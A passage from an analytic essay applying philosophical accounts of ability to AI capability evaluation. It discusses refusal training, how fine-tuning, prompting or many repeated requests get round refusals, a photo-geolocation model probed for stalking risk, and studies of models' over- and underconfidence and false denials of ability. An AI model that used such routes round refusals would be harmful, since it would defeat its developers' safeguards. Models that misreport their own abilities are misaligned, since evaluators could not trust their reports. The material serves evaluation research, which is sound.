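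Another objection concerns general abilities. Mandelkern and colleagues hold that a person has one if, in enough normal situations, some available action would lead to success. Kittle doubts that there is always a fixed set of normal situations. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty can do it only while listening to classical music. Each of them can memorise a pack, but no single set of conditions would let both succeed. Kittle thinks the speaker's intentions determine which conditions matter. For example, when Ann asks her brother whether their frail father can walk to the car, she means a walk of less than 50 metres across a flat driveway.

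The same seems true of the photograph model. A customer who asks whether it can tell where pictures were taken may want to know what will happen if he uploads one and asks. An evaluator worried about stalkers wants to know what will happen if somebody presses the model to guess. They are asking about different conditions, so saying that people don't normally press the model would not answer the evaluator's question.

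Kittle's remaining objection is that the account doesn't fit things that can't try or decide. People say that a lift can carry 3,000 pounds or that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that somebody else does the trying for the lift. The operator has an available action, such as loading the freight and pressing "up", that would result in the lift carrying the weight. Kittle answers that this won't work for the asteroid, which could wipe out most life on Earth even if nobody could do anything to bring this about.

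The suggestion about the lift works better for a chatbot than for an asteroid, because a chatbot has users. On this view, the stalker is the one who tries, and the model's assessment of its own ability matters only if it discourages him from asking again.

### Whether one success proves an ability

Suppose that Maisy dials a number at random and the safe opens. Does that show that she could open it after all? David Boylan, one of the three philosophers behind the revised conditional analysis, argues in a later solo paper, *Does Success Entail Ability?*, that the answer to this kind of question depends on whether one asks it before or after the event.

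His examples are about darts. When a terrible player has just hit the bullseye, it is hard to deny that the player was able to hit it on that throw. It also sounds absurd for the player to say beforehand, "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will." Both observations suggest that success proves ability.

A darts player may never miss the board but often hit the top half when he aims for the bottom, and the bottom half when he aims for the top. Before he throws, he knows that he will hit one half or the other. If success proved ability, then either he can hit the top or he can hit the bottom, and neither claim seems true. The result is even less plausible if the board has a million numbered regions. He will certainly hit one of them, so there would have to be a particular region that he can hit.

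Boylan's explanation is that the past is settled and the future is open. Before the throw, "I can hit the bullseye" is true only if one of the player's options settles that he will hit it. If none does, but some leave it open whether he will, the claim is neither true nor false. Once he has hit it, the outcome is settled, and it is true that he was able to. It is therefore consistent to say that he is a terrible player and that he was able to hit the bullseye on that throw. His success is normally some evidence of skill, but other information about him can outweigh it.

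Similarly, an evaluator who sees the photograph model place one picture correctly learns that it was able to place that picture, but this is weak evidence about the next one. Boylan's standard may also be stricter than evaluators want. A model that succeeds 80% of the time will probably place the next picture correctly, but on his account it isn't yet true that it can if the outcome is still open.

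This is partly because Boylan is discussing specific abilities, such as hitting the bullseye on this throw, whereas evaluators mostly care about general ones. A view that Romy Jaster defends, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), suits evaluators better. In a simplified version of this view, a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. Eighty successes in 100 would surely be enough for the ability to locate photographs. Maisy's one-in-ten-billion chance of dialling the right ten digits at random would be too low for any ability.

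Alfred Mele also distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. In the simple sense, people are able to do whatever they do, so anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll one. Intentional ability requires some control over the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about how much control it takes, and that Matthew Mandelkern has since questioned whether any sense of ability requires control. The encyclopedia suggests that control might come in degrees. If it does, Maisy has almost none, the singer has a great deal and the photograph model has somewhat less.

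### Know-how

Philosophers dispute whether being able to do something always involves knowing how to do it. If it does, then Maisy's not knowing how to open the safe fully explains why she can't open it. Gilbert Ryle treated ability and know-how as the same thing. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue instead that knowing how to do something means knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for you to do it, and that neither ability nor know-how implies the other.

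It seems that a person can know how to do something without being able to do it. A retired ski instructor who is no longer fit enough to ski can still teach others, so she apparently still knows how to ski. Some philosophers reply that she keeps the ability in a sense, because she would succeed under different circumstances. Boylan has suggested that "knows how" has two readings, and that know-how implies ability on only one of them.

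The singer's case tests the other direction, whether ability implies know-how. She can reach the note but doesn't believe that any way of singing would get her there. On Stanley and Williamson's definition, she apparently doesn't know how to reach it, so she would have an ability without the corresponding know-how. Mandelkern and colleagues hold that ability implies know-how, but not the reverse. They could reply that the singer knows how in a weaker sense, since she knows what she would have to do if the note were within her range. That reply seems reasonable, and it would apply equally to Dotty.

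The ski instructor example is also a warning to evaluators. A model might write an excellent guide to working out where a photograph was taken from road markings, vegetation and the angle of the sun, yet misplace every picture it is given. Another might place most of them correctly but be unable to explain how. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can locate pictures itself would misjudge both models by relying on questions about method.

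### Whether the photograph model is more like Maisy or the singer

The photograph model succeeded once the evaluator told it to guess, without explaining how to locate a picture or where any of them had been taken. Telling Maisy to dial anyway would not have helped her. The model is therefore like the singer, because it already had a method and was mistaken about how well the method would work.

The evidence would be weaker if the evaluator had needed to provide the method. Suppose he told the model to check which side of the road the cars were on, read any signs, compare the bollards and rule out countries one by one. If the model succeeded only with those instructions, he might have supplied part of the capability. He might also have just reminded it to use what it already knew, since comparing bollards helps only if you know which countries have which. The evaluator could test this by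 trying the bare instruction and the detailed one on the same new pictures. If the scores are close, the method was probably the model's own.

The model's low confidence isn't much of a reason to compare it with Maisy. It might assign the right street a probability of only 40% but every other street a far lower one. Its best guess would then reflect information about the picture, like the guess of Schwarz's man who is unsure of the digits of pi. Maisy, by contrast, has no more reason to choose 448-961-5237 than any other number.

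The number of attempts matters too. If Maisy can keep trying, she does have a method, which is to dial every number in turn. This would take far too long by hand, but a machine that tried 1,000 combinations a second would get through all ten billion in under four months. A model that found the right street only after thousands of guesses, and was told each time whether it was right, would be more like this machine than like the singer. Evaluators should therefore report how many guesses they allowed and what feedback they gave the model between them.

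Schwarz's weaker reading of "can" is no use for judging danger, because in that sense even a program that prints random words can write out the recipe for a pathogen. But counting only the capabilities that a model recognises would be too strict, because the singer can sing the note without knowing it. The sensible test is whether the model can succeed without help that contains the answer.

### Options and belief

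Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options. A theorist needs to say what the options are before ranking them, and it isn't obvious whether they include acts the agent doesn't believe it can do.

A theory could count only the acts that the agent believes are available. It would then exclude the singer's high C. It would also include taking a red sweet among Larry's options if he didn't know about his phobia, so it might recommend something that he can't do. If the theory instead counted everything that an agent could in fact do, it might recommend that Maisy open the safe, which is advice that she can't follow.

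A third possibility is to treat options as attempts. Boylan adopts this view for simplicity and notes that Brian Hedden endorses a similar one on independent grounds. The singer then has the option of trying to sing the note, whatever she thinks will happen, and her doubts affect only how good the option looks to her. Maisy has the option of trying any number, but no reason to prefer one to another. This seems to handle both women's cases fairly well, but it doesn't obviously help with Larry, who can't even try, and Boylan says that a comatose patient arguably can't try to do anything.

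Schwarz ties options to obligation instead. He counts an act as an option if the agent can do it transparently, so opening the door is an option for Dotty even though she believes it isn't. He allows that, relative to her information, it may not be true that she ought to open it. John Maier holds that whatever an agent does was an option, even if the agent did it by luck. Schwarz objects that options in Maier's sense have no simple connection with what anyone ought to do.

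Much of this disagreement may be about what a list of options is for. A list meant to help the singer decide has to start from what she believes, but one meant for her teacher, who is judging whether she made the most of her voice, should include the note even if she doesn't know she can sing it.

The difference between a missing option and an underrated one also matters for a model that makes plans. Suppose the model searching an online profile for its owner's city thinks the photographs have a 5% chance of revealing it. It will probably search the text first. But if that fails and looking at the photographs takes almost no effort, a 5% chance is worth trying, and the model will discover that it is better at working out the city from photographs than it thought. A model that never considers the photographs won't discover this.

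The table compares what the accounts imply before anyone makes an attempt. None of these philosophers discusses the singer or the photograph model, so the last two columns are inferences from their views. Kittle has no row because his paper mainly criticises other accounts.

| Account | Can Maisy open the safe? | Can the singer reach the note? | Can the model locate photographs? |
|---|---|---|---|
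| Conditional analysis | No, she would fail if she tried | Yes | Yes, for most pictures |
| Schwarz, effective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schwarz, transparent | No | Yes | Probably, if a model can have justified beliefs |
| Mandelkern and colleagues, subjective | Not clearly true | Unclear, as she may have no good reason to try | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Mandelkern and colleagues, objective | Yes, she just has to dial the right number | Yes | Yes, for most pictures |
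| Boylan | Neither true nor false, if she can only dial at random | Yes, if trying guarantees success | Neither true nor false of a single picture, if the outcome is open |
| Jaster | No | Yes | Yes, if 80% is high enough |
| Mele, simple ability | Only if she happens to open it | Yes | Yes, for the pictures it places |
| Mele, intentional ability | No | Probably | Depends on how much control is necessary |

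## Abilities that an agent cannot bring itself to use

A singer who doubts that she can reach a high C needs only a reason to try. Larry has a phobia of red sweets that stops him from trying to take one, and it could still stop him if he had every reason to try. Neither of them tries, but both would succeed if they did. The same may be true of a model that refuses a request and of one that wrongly says it can't fulfil it.

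### Phobia, addiction and care

Larry's case comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who told it about himself in 1968. In the passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Lehrer does not take any of the red sugar balls in a bowl because he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He is "utterly unable to touch one", although he counts as able under the conditional analysis.

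A defender could reply that Lehrer has lost only a psychological ability. His hand works and the bowl is within reach, so he keeps the non-psychological ability, which is all the analysis was meant to cover. According to the encyclopedia, however, the ordinary notion of ability seems to include both kinds. If a host asks whether Larry can eat the dessert, "yes, if he tried" is a bad answer, though it might satisfy a doctor testing his grip.

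The unwilling addict in Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is a different case. He wants the drug, but he also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to win. He fights the craving as hard as he can and always loses. Because he tries to refrain and fails, the conditional analysis correctly implies that he can't refrain. It gives the wrong answer when something prevents a person from trying at all.

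Frankfurt later wrote about acts that a person cannot will. In one of his examples, a mother decides that it would be best to give up her child for adoption but finds, when the moment comes, that she can't go through with it, though she may still think it would be best. Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity. Unlike the addict, she doesn't want to be rid of whatever is stopping her, because it comes from what she cares about most. Like Larry, she still counts as able under the conditional analysis, because she would hand the child over if she tried. So being unable to try isn't always a disorder, and people may not discover this inability in themselves until they are about to act.

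Gary Watson doubts that cravings defeat people by brute strength. A gale can knock a man over while he resists it, but a man who gives in to a craving walks to the dealer and pays. In *Disordered Appetites* (1999), Watson argues that someone who gives in is more like a collaborator than a beaten resistance fighter. He still thinks addiction can badly damage self-control, partly because cravings distract people and distort their judgement.

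Hanna Pickard goes further in *Psychopathology and the Ability to Do Otherwise* (2015), arguing that addiction makes refraining harder without removing the ability to refrain. Many addicts quit without treatment as they get older, and some programmes get results by giving patients vouchers for clean drug tests. A voucher gives a patient a reason to refrain but no new skill, so it is hard to see how it could help someone who couldn't refrain. This seems to be strong evidence against the view that addicts in general are helpless, but it is weaker evidence about any one person at his worst moment, when a voucher might make no difference.

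If Watson is right, the addict fails because at some point he stops trying. The conditional analysis then implies that he is able to refrain so long as continued effort would succeed, even if he is as unable to keep trying as Larry is to reach for the bowl. This matches Pickard's conclusion, but the analysis would imply the same thing whatever the evidence about vouchers had shown.

### Whether fear masks an ability

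The new dispositionalists, including the philosophers Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, have tried to keep what was attractive in the conditional analysis. They start from dispositions such as fragility. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if struck. They hold that an ability is a disposition to do something when one tries to.

In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) use a handstand to show the appeal of treating abilities as dispositions. Someone who has learned to do a handstand doesn't lose the ability whenever she is drunk or on a rocking boat, even though she would fall over if she tried. The boat masks her ability, just as packing material masks a glass's fragility.

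Fear can hide an ability without removing it. A pianist with stage fright hits wrong notes because her hands are shaking, but she can still play the piano. The case of a man who is too frightened to touch a spider is different, because his fear stops him from trying at all. Vetter and Jaster call cases like his "averted attempts" and hold that he lacks the ability to touch the spider, even though whatever would guide his hand is intact.

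According to Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, the new dispositionalists' own theory treats Lehrer's example like a dead wire fitted with a device that would make it live as soon as anything touched it, rather than simply treating Larry's fear as a mask. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it is dead now. Likewise, Larry would take the sweet if he tried, but only because he would no longer have the phobia in any situation where he tried. On this comparison, he lacks the ability and would gain it along with the power to try.

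Fara reaches a similar verdict by arguing that nothing has a disposition to respond to conditions it can't be in. A rubber ball nailed to a wall can't be dropped, so it has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Randolph Clarke objects that salt would then stop being soluble if someone sealed it in an unbreakable container, which is hard to believe.

Vihvelin's answer is closer to the idea of a mask. As Vetter and Jaster apply it to Betty, a patient in a coma, she can't raise her arm if the coma has disabled the mechanism that would raise it when she tried. If the coma has left that mechanism alone and prevents only the trying, the answer to whether she can raise her arm is "yes and no". In some conversations it makes sense to say that she is able to raise her arm but unable to try. In others, people would ignore the distinction and say that she can't raise it.

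Vihvelin also distinguishes a skill from a "narrow ability", which Kittle, in *Abilities to do otherwise*, explains as the skill plus the psychological and physical capacity to use it. A good cyclist who has drunk a bottle of vodka still has the skill of riding a bicycle but not the narrow ability. The man who is afraid of spiders presumably has the skill of picking up small objects but lacks the narrow ability to pick up this one. Curing his fear would give him that ability without teaching him a new skill.

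Vetter and Jaster don't think that intact mechanisms are enough to give someone an ability. Suppose Betty's coma prevents her from having any thoughts but preserves everything that would take her from one thought to the next. If the problem of adding 279 and 315 came into her mind, she would reach 594. There is still a good sense in which she can't add them, because having an ability in that sense includes being able to start, and she can't.

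### Trying what one thinks impossible

Some people never try because they think they would fail. Dotty stays in an unlocked room because she believes the door is locked, not because she is afraid of it. Does her belief stop her from trying to open the door in the way Larry's phobia stops him?

Someone can try to do a thing while certain that it is impossible. A patient whose arm has gone numb can try to lift it when a doctor asks, even if he is sure that it won't move. He couldn't do so if trying required an intention to succeed and nobody could intend what they were certain was impossible. Dotty could likewise push the door to satisfy a friend who didn't believe her. Even if this counted only as pushing the door, and not as trying to open it, the door would open.

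So a belief that one can't do something usually takes away the reason to try but not the power to. Larry has a reason to try but lacks the power to. The two cases aren't always so distinct, because doubt can also spoil an attempt. A singer who expects her voice to crack may hold back, miss the note and conclude that she was right. Her teacher couldn't tell from one feeble try whether she can reach the note, and would need to get a wholehearted attempt from her.

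Dotty seems to be mistaken about her options rather than compelled to stay in the room. Nothing prevents her from trying to leave, and nothing defeats her efforts as the craving defeats those of Frankfurt's addict. The same would be true of an addict who could refrain but had become convinced that he couldn't. He might sincerely say "I can't help it", and he would have no way of finding out that he was wrong, since he never tries to refrain.

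### Whether people judge that someone "had to"

People may use words such as "forced" more loosely than this. Kirfel, Mandelkern and Phillips open *Representations of what's possible reflect others' epistemic states* with the story of Chris McCandless, who lived for 113 days in an abandoned bus in the Alaskan wilderness. When he decided to leave, the river he had crossed on the way in was too high. There was a hand-operated cable car half a mile downstream, but he didn't know about it because his map was basic and out of date. He went back to the bus to wait for rescue, and died. The story raises the question of whether he had to go back.

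McCandless's case is the opening illustration, and the experiments used 16 other scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, Brad and his friends are lost in the mountains in extreme cold, with little food or water, and a rescue crew may arrive before long. In the "knowledge" version, Brad knows there is a town five miles away. In the "ignorance" version, he wrongly believes they are nowhere near civilisation.

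In the first study, 420 people each read six scenarios and listed five things that the character could do. They then rated how probable, moral and normal each option would be, from 0 to 100. In both versions, the options that came to mind first tended to get the highest ratings. The responses showed the researchers which possibilities people see for a character who knows about the town and for one who doesn't.

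In the second study, 401 participants judged whether characters were forced to act as they did. Each participant read eight scenarios, learned what the character in each had decided to do, and rated how far they agreed that the character "had to" do it. Each scenario had six possible decisions, and Brad's ranged from searching for water to stealing all the food.

Kirfel and colleagues expected the answer to depend on whether better options were available. For each decision, they calculated the chance that an option drawn at random from the first study's lists would have a higher average rating. If the chance was 90%, Brad had plenty of better options, so they expected people not to think he had to do what he did. People's answers fitted this prediction closely, with a correlation of −0.89 in the knowledge versions and −0.87 in the ignorance versions, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation.

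These correlations alone don't show that ignorance matters, because a sensible decision looks sensible in both versions. A more informative test compared judgements with each set of lists separately. Judgements about the ignorant characters fitted the options people had listed for ignorant characters better than those listed for informed ones, and the reverse held for informed characters. The changes between versions also matched, though less closely. When ignorance left a character with fewer better alternatives, people tended to agree more that he had to do what he did (a correlation of −0.50). For example, they thought Brad was slightly more forced to steal the food and water when he didn't know about the town.

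So a person's ignorance of a way out does seem to make others more willing to say that he had no choice, but that is a weaker claim than saying he was compelled. Participants agreed much more strongly that Brad had to search for water than that he had to steal, and nobody would call a sensible search for water a compulsion. "Had to" may often mean only that there was nothing better to do. Kirfel and colleagues leave open why ignorance has this effect. It might change what people think was possible for Brad, or it might instead change how moral or rational his decision seems.

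Brad is also mistaken about a town, not about himself. His case would be closer to the singer's if he knew about the town but wrongly thought he was too weak to walk five miles. People might then excuse him just as readily, or they might feel he should at least have set out.

### What refusal training changes

Harding and Sharadin use the difference between trying and succeeding to explain refusal training, which makes a model decline certain requests. In the method they discuss, people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer uses those predictions to train the first model. After this training, the model produces hate speech in far fewer situations.

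Harding and Sharadin think that, for most capabilities, training a model to refuse makes it try less often but doesn't change how well it does when it tries. One reason is that this training alters the model much less than its original training did, and the usual techniques penalise large departures from its earlier outputs. Further fine-tuning can also easily undo the refusals, even by accident, and suitable prompts can get round them. This is good evidence about the models of the time, but all of it dates from 2023 or earlier. A newer method that altered a model more deeply might also damage the capability.

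The same difference affects what a successful attack on a model's refusals shows. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues that counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task. A model that confidently gave useless instructions for building a bomb would meet that standard, so the score measures how often attacks overcome refusals, not how dangerous the answers are.

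A model that never tries to produce hate speech, whatever anyone types, is the hard case for Harding and Sharadin's definition. They think it would be natural to say that training had removed its ability. But the definition depends on what would happen if the model tried, and it might still produce hate speech if it did. This is Lehrer's objection about Larry, applied to a model. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that the conditional is either true or false here, because their notion of trying is so thin. We can imagine Larry without his phobia, but it is less clear what to imagine for the model.

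To fix this, they suggest adopting Mandelkern and colleagues' revision, under which a model can do X if trying some practically available action would typically lead to X. Since a language model may not decide anything, they measure an action's availability by its probability rather than by whether the model could reasonably decide on it. They add up the probabilities of all outputs that would count as performing the action, and the higher the total, the more available the action is.

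Suppose a model never attempts hate speech when a user asks for it, but readily writes a play in which a bigoted character's lines are hate speech. On the amended definition it has the ability, because writing the play is available to it. For the perfect refuser, every output that would lead to hate speech has a probability of practically zero, so the definition now gives the intuitive result that it lacks the ability.

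The repair has a drawback that Harding and Sharadin don't discuss. It makes what a model can do depend partly on what it is likely to do, and evaluators try hard to keep the two separate. It also fits poorly with Harding and Sharadin's view that success after a small amount of fine-tuning is indirect evidence about the original model. Suppose the perfect refuser wrote fluent hate speech after being fine-tuned on a few examples. This would suggest that it had the ability all along, but under the amended definition it would have lacked the ability before fine-tuning.

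In Vihvelin's terms, the perfect refuser's training left its skill intact but removed its narrow ability, much as the phobia did to the man faced with the spider. A perfect output filter leaves both intact because it acts outside the model. An evaluator would tell a developer more by reporting that the perfect refuser has the skill, and how little fine-tuning it took to bring it out, than by ruling on whether the word "can" applies.

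### Refusal compared with mistaken denial

If one version of the photograph model responds to every photograph with "I will not help to locate people", and another always responds with "I cannot tell from a picture", neither is attempting the task, and the two might be equally good at it.

The two models should respond differently when the evaluator tries to get past the reply. The model that denies the ability may answer if it is told to guess anyway, or told that it correctly located 80 of the last 100 pictures. Neither prompt gives the refusing model a reason to answer, because its refusal wasn't based on its chances of success. If the picture shows an empty mountain pass, with nobody to protect, the refusing model may name the place, while the other still says that it can't tell.

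These are predictions rather than findings. The two blocks can also occur together. An evaluator who had removed a model's refusals might then get the answer "I cannot tell from a picture" and take it for an honest report of inability, when a second block remained.

A model could even be a perfect denier, answering "I cannot tell" whatever anyone said to it. The amended definition would treat it exactly like the perfect refuser. But it would be odd to keep calling its problem a mistaken belief. Dotty changes her mind when somebody opens the door in front of her. If a model's denials never change, even when an evaluator shows the model its own record of success, they are more like Larry's phobia than Dotty's mistake.

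### Where the comparison with people fails

Frankfurt's addict is in conflict with himself, which is a large part of what makes his condition a compulsion. A model's refusal is no evidence that it wants to comply and can't. The mother who can't give up her child also differs from the model, because her inability comes from what she cares about, whereas a developer chose the model's refusals and trained them in. She may still seem a better comparison than the addict, since she isn't struggling against an alien desire.

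Repeated requests also affect people and models differently. If someone offers Larry the bowl a thousand times, he will remember the earlier offers, and his last response will probably be much like his first. A user can make the same request of a model in a thousand new conversations, none of which need affect the next. If the model makes an attempt once in 1,000 requests on average, and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in those thousand conversations is about 63%. A reluctance that would count as a complete inability in a person may therefore only delay a model's use of an ability.

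Vetter and Jaster's point about starting doesn't carry over straightforwardly to AI systems either. Betty can't add 279 and 315 because nothing puts the problem into her mind. If a visitor could feed the two numbers into her intact mechanisms and read off the answer, her inability to begin wouldn't matter to him. A user does roughly this when he prompts a chatbot. A model working through a long task by itself is closer to Betty, because it may have nobody to suggest looking at the photographs.

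## What models know about their own capabilities

A model working alone on a long task has to judge which approaches are worth trying. Researchers usually test this judgement by asking a model how likely it is to succeed at something and then having it try. An early paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Later studies asked for predictions about whole tasks, such as repairing a fault in a large program, where any of dozens of steps can go wrong.

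### Predicting success at programming

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. In the simplest, they showed each model 1,140 short programming tasks and asked for the percentage chance that it would solve each in a single attempt. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to a very costly mistake. The models then attempted every task separately. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model might otherwise solve the problem before making its prediction.

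They measured overconfidence as the average prediction minus the actual success rate. A model that predicts 70% on average and solves 40% of the tasks is overconfident by 30 percentage points. They also measured discriminatory power, which is how well the predictions separate the tasks a model can solve from those it can't. This is the chance that the model gave a higher prediction to a randomly chosen task it solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

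A model can distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it will fail and still greatly overestimate its success rate. Suppose it solves 40% of tasks, and predicts a 90% chance of success on each task it solves and 85% on each task it fails. Its predictions separate the two groups perfectly, but they average 87%, which is 47 points too high.

All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. Newer and larger GPT and Llama models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones. Only the Claude family showed an improving trend, with overconfidence falling steadily as the models became more capable. But most Claude models were worse at telling which tasks they could solve than several of the GPT and Llama models.

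The next experiment tested whether models learn from experience. Each model played a software contractor and was offered nine programming tasks, one after another. For each task it accepted, it earned a dollar if its code worked and lost a dollar if it didn't. There were 512 such sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so the model could solve half of the tasks overall. A model that accepted every task would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect judgement would average 50 cents per offer.

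Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half. Its profits rose, although it got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Every model kept predicting that it would succeed more than half the time.

Each model nearly always accepted offers when its stated confidence was above a certain level and declined them when it was below. Barkan and colleagues take this as some support for treating the stated percentages as real estimates. It also suggests that a model that underrates its ability at a task will tend not to attempt it.

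In the last experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software repairs, with up to 70 actions for each, and estimated their chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, even though they had more information about the problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting gave no better estimates than the others.

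### Later tests of overconfidence

Newer models are also overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult software repairs, then asked the same models to review the finished code and estimate the chance of success. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but the true success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 61% against 27%. Before any work had begun, Gemini's average estimate was 99%.

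*Blind Spots* (2026) compares small models with larger ones on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

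Models are also slow to notice when a task has become impossible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, removed a tool that each task required, such as the payment system for a task that involved a payment. The models were supposed to stop, but GPT-5.5 carried on in 23.5% of cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. These failures are weaker evidence about self-knowledge because the models lacked a tool, not a skill.

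### Why an overconfident model can still underrate itself

A model can be overconfident on average and still underestimate its ability at particular tasks. Unrecognised capabilities therefore need not be rare, even though models in these results seem to expect success at nearly everything. Suppose a model can do 400 tasks out of 1,000. It predicts success on 700, including 350 that it can do, but not on the other 50 that it can do.

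| | Can do | Cannot do | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts success | 350 | 350 | 700 |
| Predicts failure | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The model is overconfident by 30 points, yet it can do 50 tasks that it predicts it can't. These make up 12.5% of the tasks it can do, which is its miss rate.

A model's overconfidence reveals little about its miss rate. A model that can do 400 of 1,000 tasks but predicts success on 700 is overconfident by 30 points. It could recognise all 400 of its capabilities and wrongly claim 300 more, or recognise only 100 and wrongly claim all 600 tasks it can't do, which would leave 300 capabilities unrecognised. Even a model with no overconfidence could have a high miss rate. If it predicted success on 400 tasks but could do only 250 of those, it would miss 150 of its 400 capabilities.

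Barkan and colleagues don't state a miss rate, but one could be calculated from their data. Suppose a model accepts half of the contracts and earns an average of 20 cents per offer. It must have succeeded on 35% of all offers and failed on 15%. Since half of the offers were solvable, it must also have declined solvable tasks in 15% of offers, which is 30% of the tasks it could do. Some of these misses might reflect caution more than a mistaken belief, because the models were risk-averse and might turn down a task they thought they would probably solve.

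The experiment also gave models no way to discover that they had underrated themselves, because a model that declined a contract never learned whether it would have succeeded. The instructions told models to take note of contracts they had accepted and failed, as a sign of overconfidence, but did not mention underconfidence.

Some scores combine both kinds of mistake. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer 453 very hard questions. In separate conversations, they asked each model whether it could answer each question correctly. A model's score is the share of questions for which its yes or no matched the result. The model in the table would score 60%, because it is right about 350 tasks that it can do and 250 that it can't. A model with the same abilities that always said no would also score 60%, because it would be right about the 600 tasks it can't do, even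 though it would be wrong about all 400 that it can.

Li and colleagues also compared the models with 36 people. Even the lowest-scoring human group did far better than the median model on self-awareness. But this category covers more than knowing one's limits, and the researchers fixed people's score for recognising their own work at 100%. The gap may therefore be weak evidence that people are better at judging what they can do.

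Kaddour and colleagues report a figure close to a miss rate, finding that when the code worked, 11% of the models' predictions had put the chance of success below 30%. When the code failed, 62% of predictions had put the chance at 70% or more. The models were therefore underconfident about successes much less often than they were overconfident about failures.

The 11% figure is only a rough guide. It combines results from three models and several ways of asking, and the models produced only about 84 successful repairs in total. The models made some of their predictions after seeing the finished code, so a low prediction may reflect doubt about that code rather than about the model's abilities.

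Claude Opus 4.5 became underconfident on average. Three-quarters of the way through the repairs, it predicted a 17% chance of success on average, but it succeeded 27% of the time. Between the quarter-way and three-quarter points, its confidence fell by 46 percentage points on repairs that eventually succeeded and by 38 on those that failed, so the drop did not help identify the failures.

Reducing overconfidence could make models more likely to overlook capabilities they have. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for bugs before predicting whether code would work, GPT-5.2-Codex became less overconfident. However, its predictions of success fell by about 11 points for working code and 12 points for faulty code, so it became no better at telling the two apart.

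Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, found a related drawback. They used an automated search to improve the instructions and software surrounding GPT-5.5. One version rewarded the model only for stopping when a task was impossible, and the other also rewarded it for completing possible tasks. On possible command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 wrongly gave up 4.4% of the time with the first version and 0.7% with the second. Some of those tasks may still have been too hard for the model, so stopping may not always have lost it a success. In a separate set of customer-service tasks, though, rewarding only stopping reduced its successes from 19 of 32 possible tasks to nine. These were single runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

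### Models that deny what they can do

Other studies examine cases closer to the photograph model's outright denial. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examines true-or-false questions that models had answered "unknown". The researchers asked the questions again without that option, which is much like telling the photograph model to guess.

A model that guessed every answer would still be right half the time, so the researchers had to correct for guessing. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions from knowledge and guesses the rest, its accuracy should be *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* is twice the accuracy minus one. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across models and sets of questions, which puts *k* between 5% and 67%. The overall estimate of *k* was about 32%.

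This is good evidence that models sometimes reply "unknown" when they could have given an answer. The 32% estimate covers only the cases that the researchers selected for the rerun, so it doesn't show that 32% of all "unknown" replies are mistaken. In some cases, the model may also have been able to offer only a tentative guess.

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), researchers asked models to write a question that they would probably get wrong, along with the correct answer and the reason they might fail. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they clearly could answer. The request was awkward because a suitable question needs a trick, such as multiplying two large prime numbers and asking for the originals. The models may have failed to think of a trick and then invented a reason to satisfy the user, so their answers may not be real denials of ability.

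A more striking case is a model's ability to detect interference with its own workings. Language models represent concepts as patterns of activity inside the network. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added the pattern for a concept such as "death" while the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the start of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability of a "yes" was only 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one.

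The researchers then examined the network's 64 layers, which process the text in turn. They found a strong signal around layer 60 that an injection had happened, but it faded in the last few layers before the answer. When they gave the model a document explaining how it might detect an injection, the probability of a correct "yes" rose to 39.9%, with only a 0.8% probability of a false alarm. The model had originally denied the injection, not its ability to detect one, but an evaluator who had seen only those answers would have concluded that it lacked the ability.

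A model can give the wrong answer about itself even when the right one is present inside it, and training it to refuse requests may be one cause. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the mechanisms behind introspection and refusal work against each other in many current models, so refusal training may make a model's reports about itself less accurate. This would matter for dangerous capabilities because developers train models to refuse requests that involve them.

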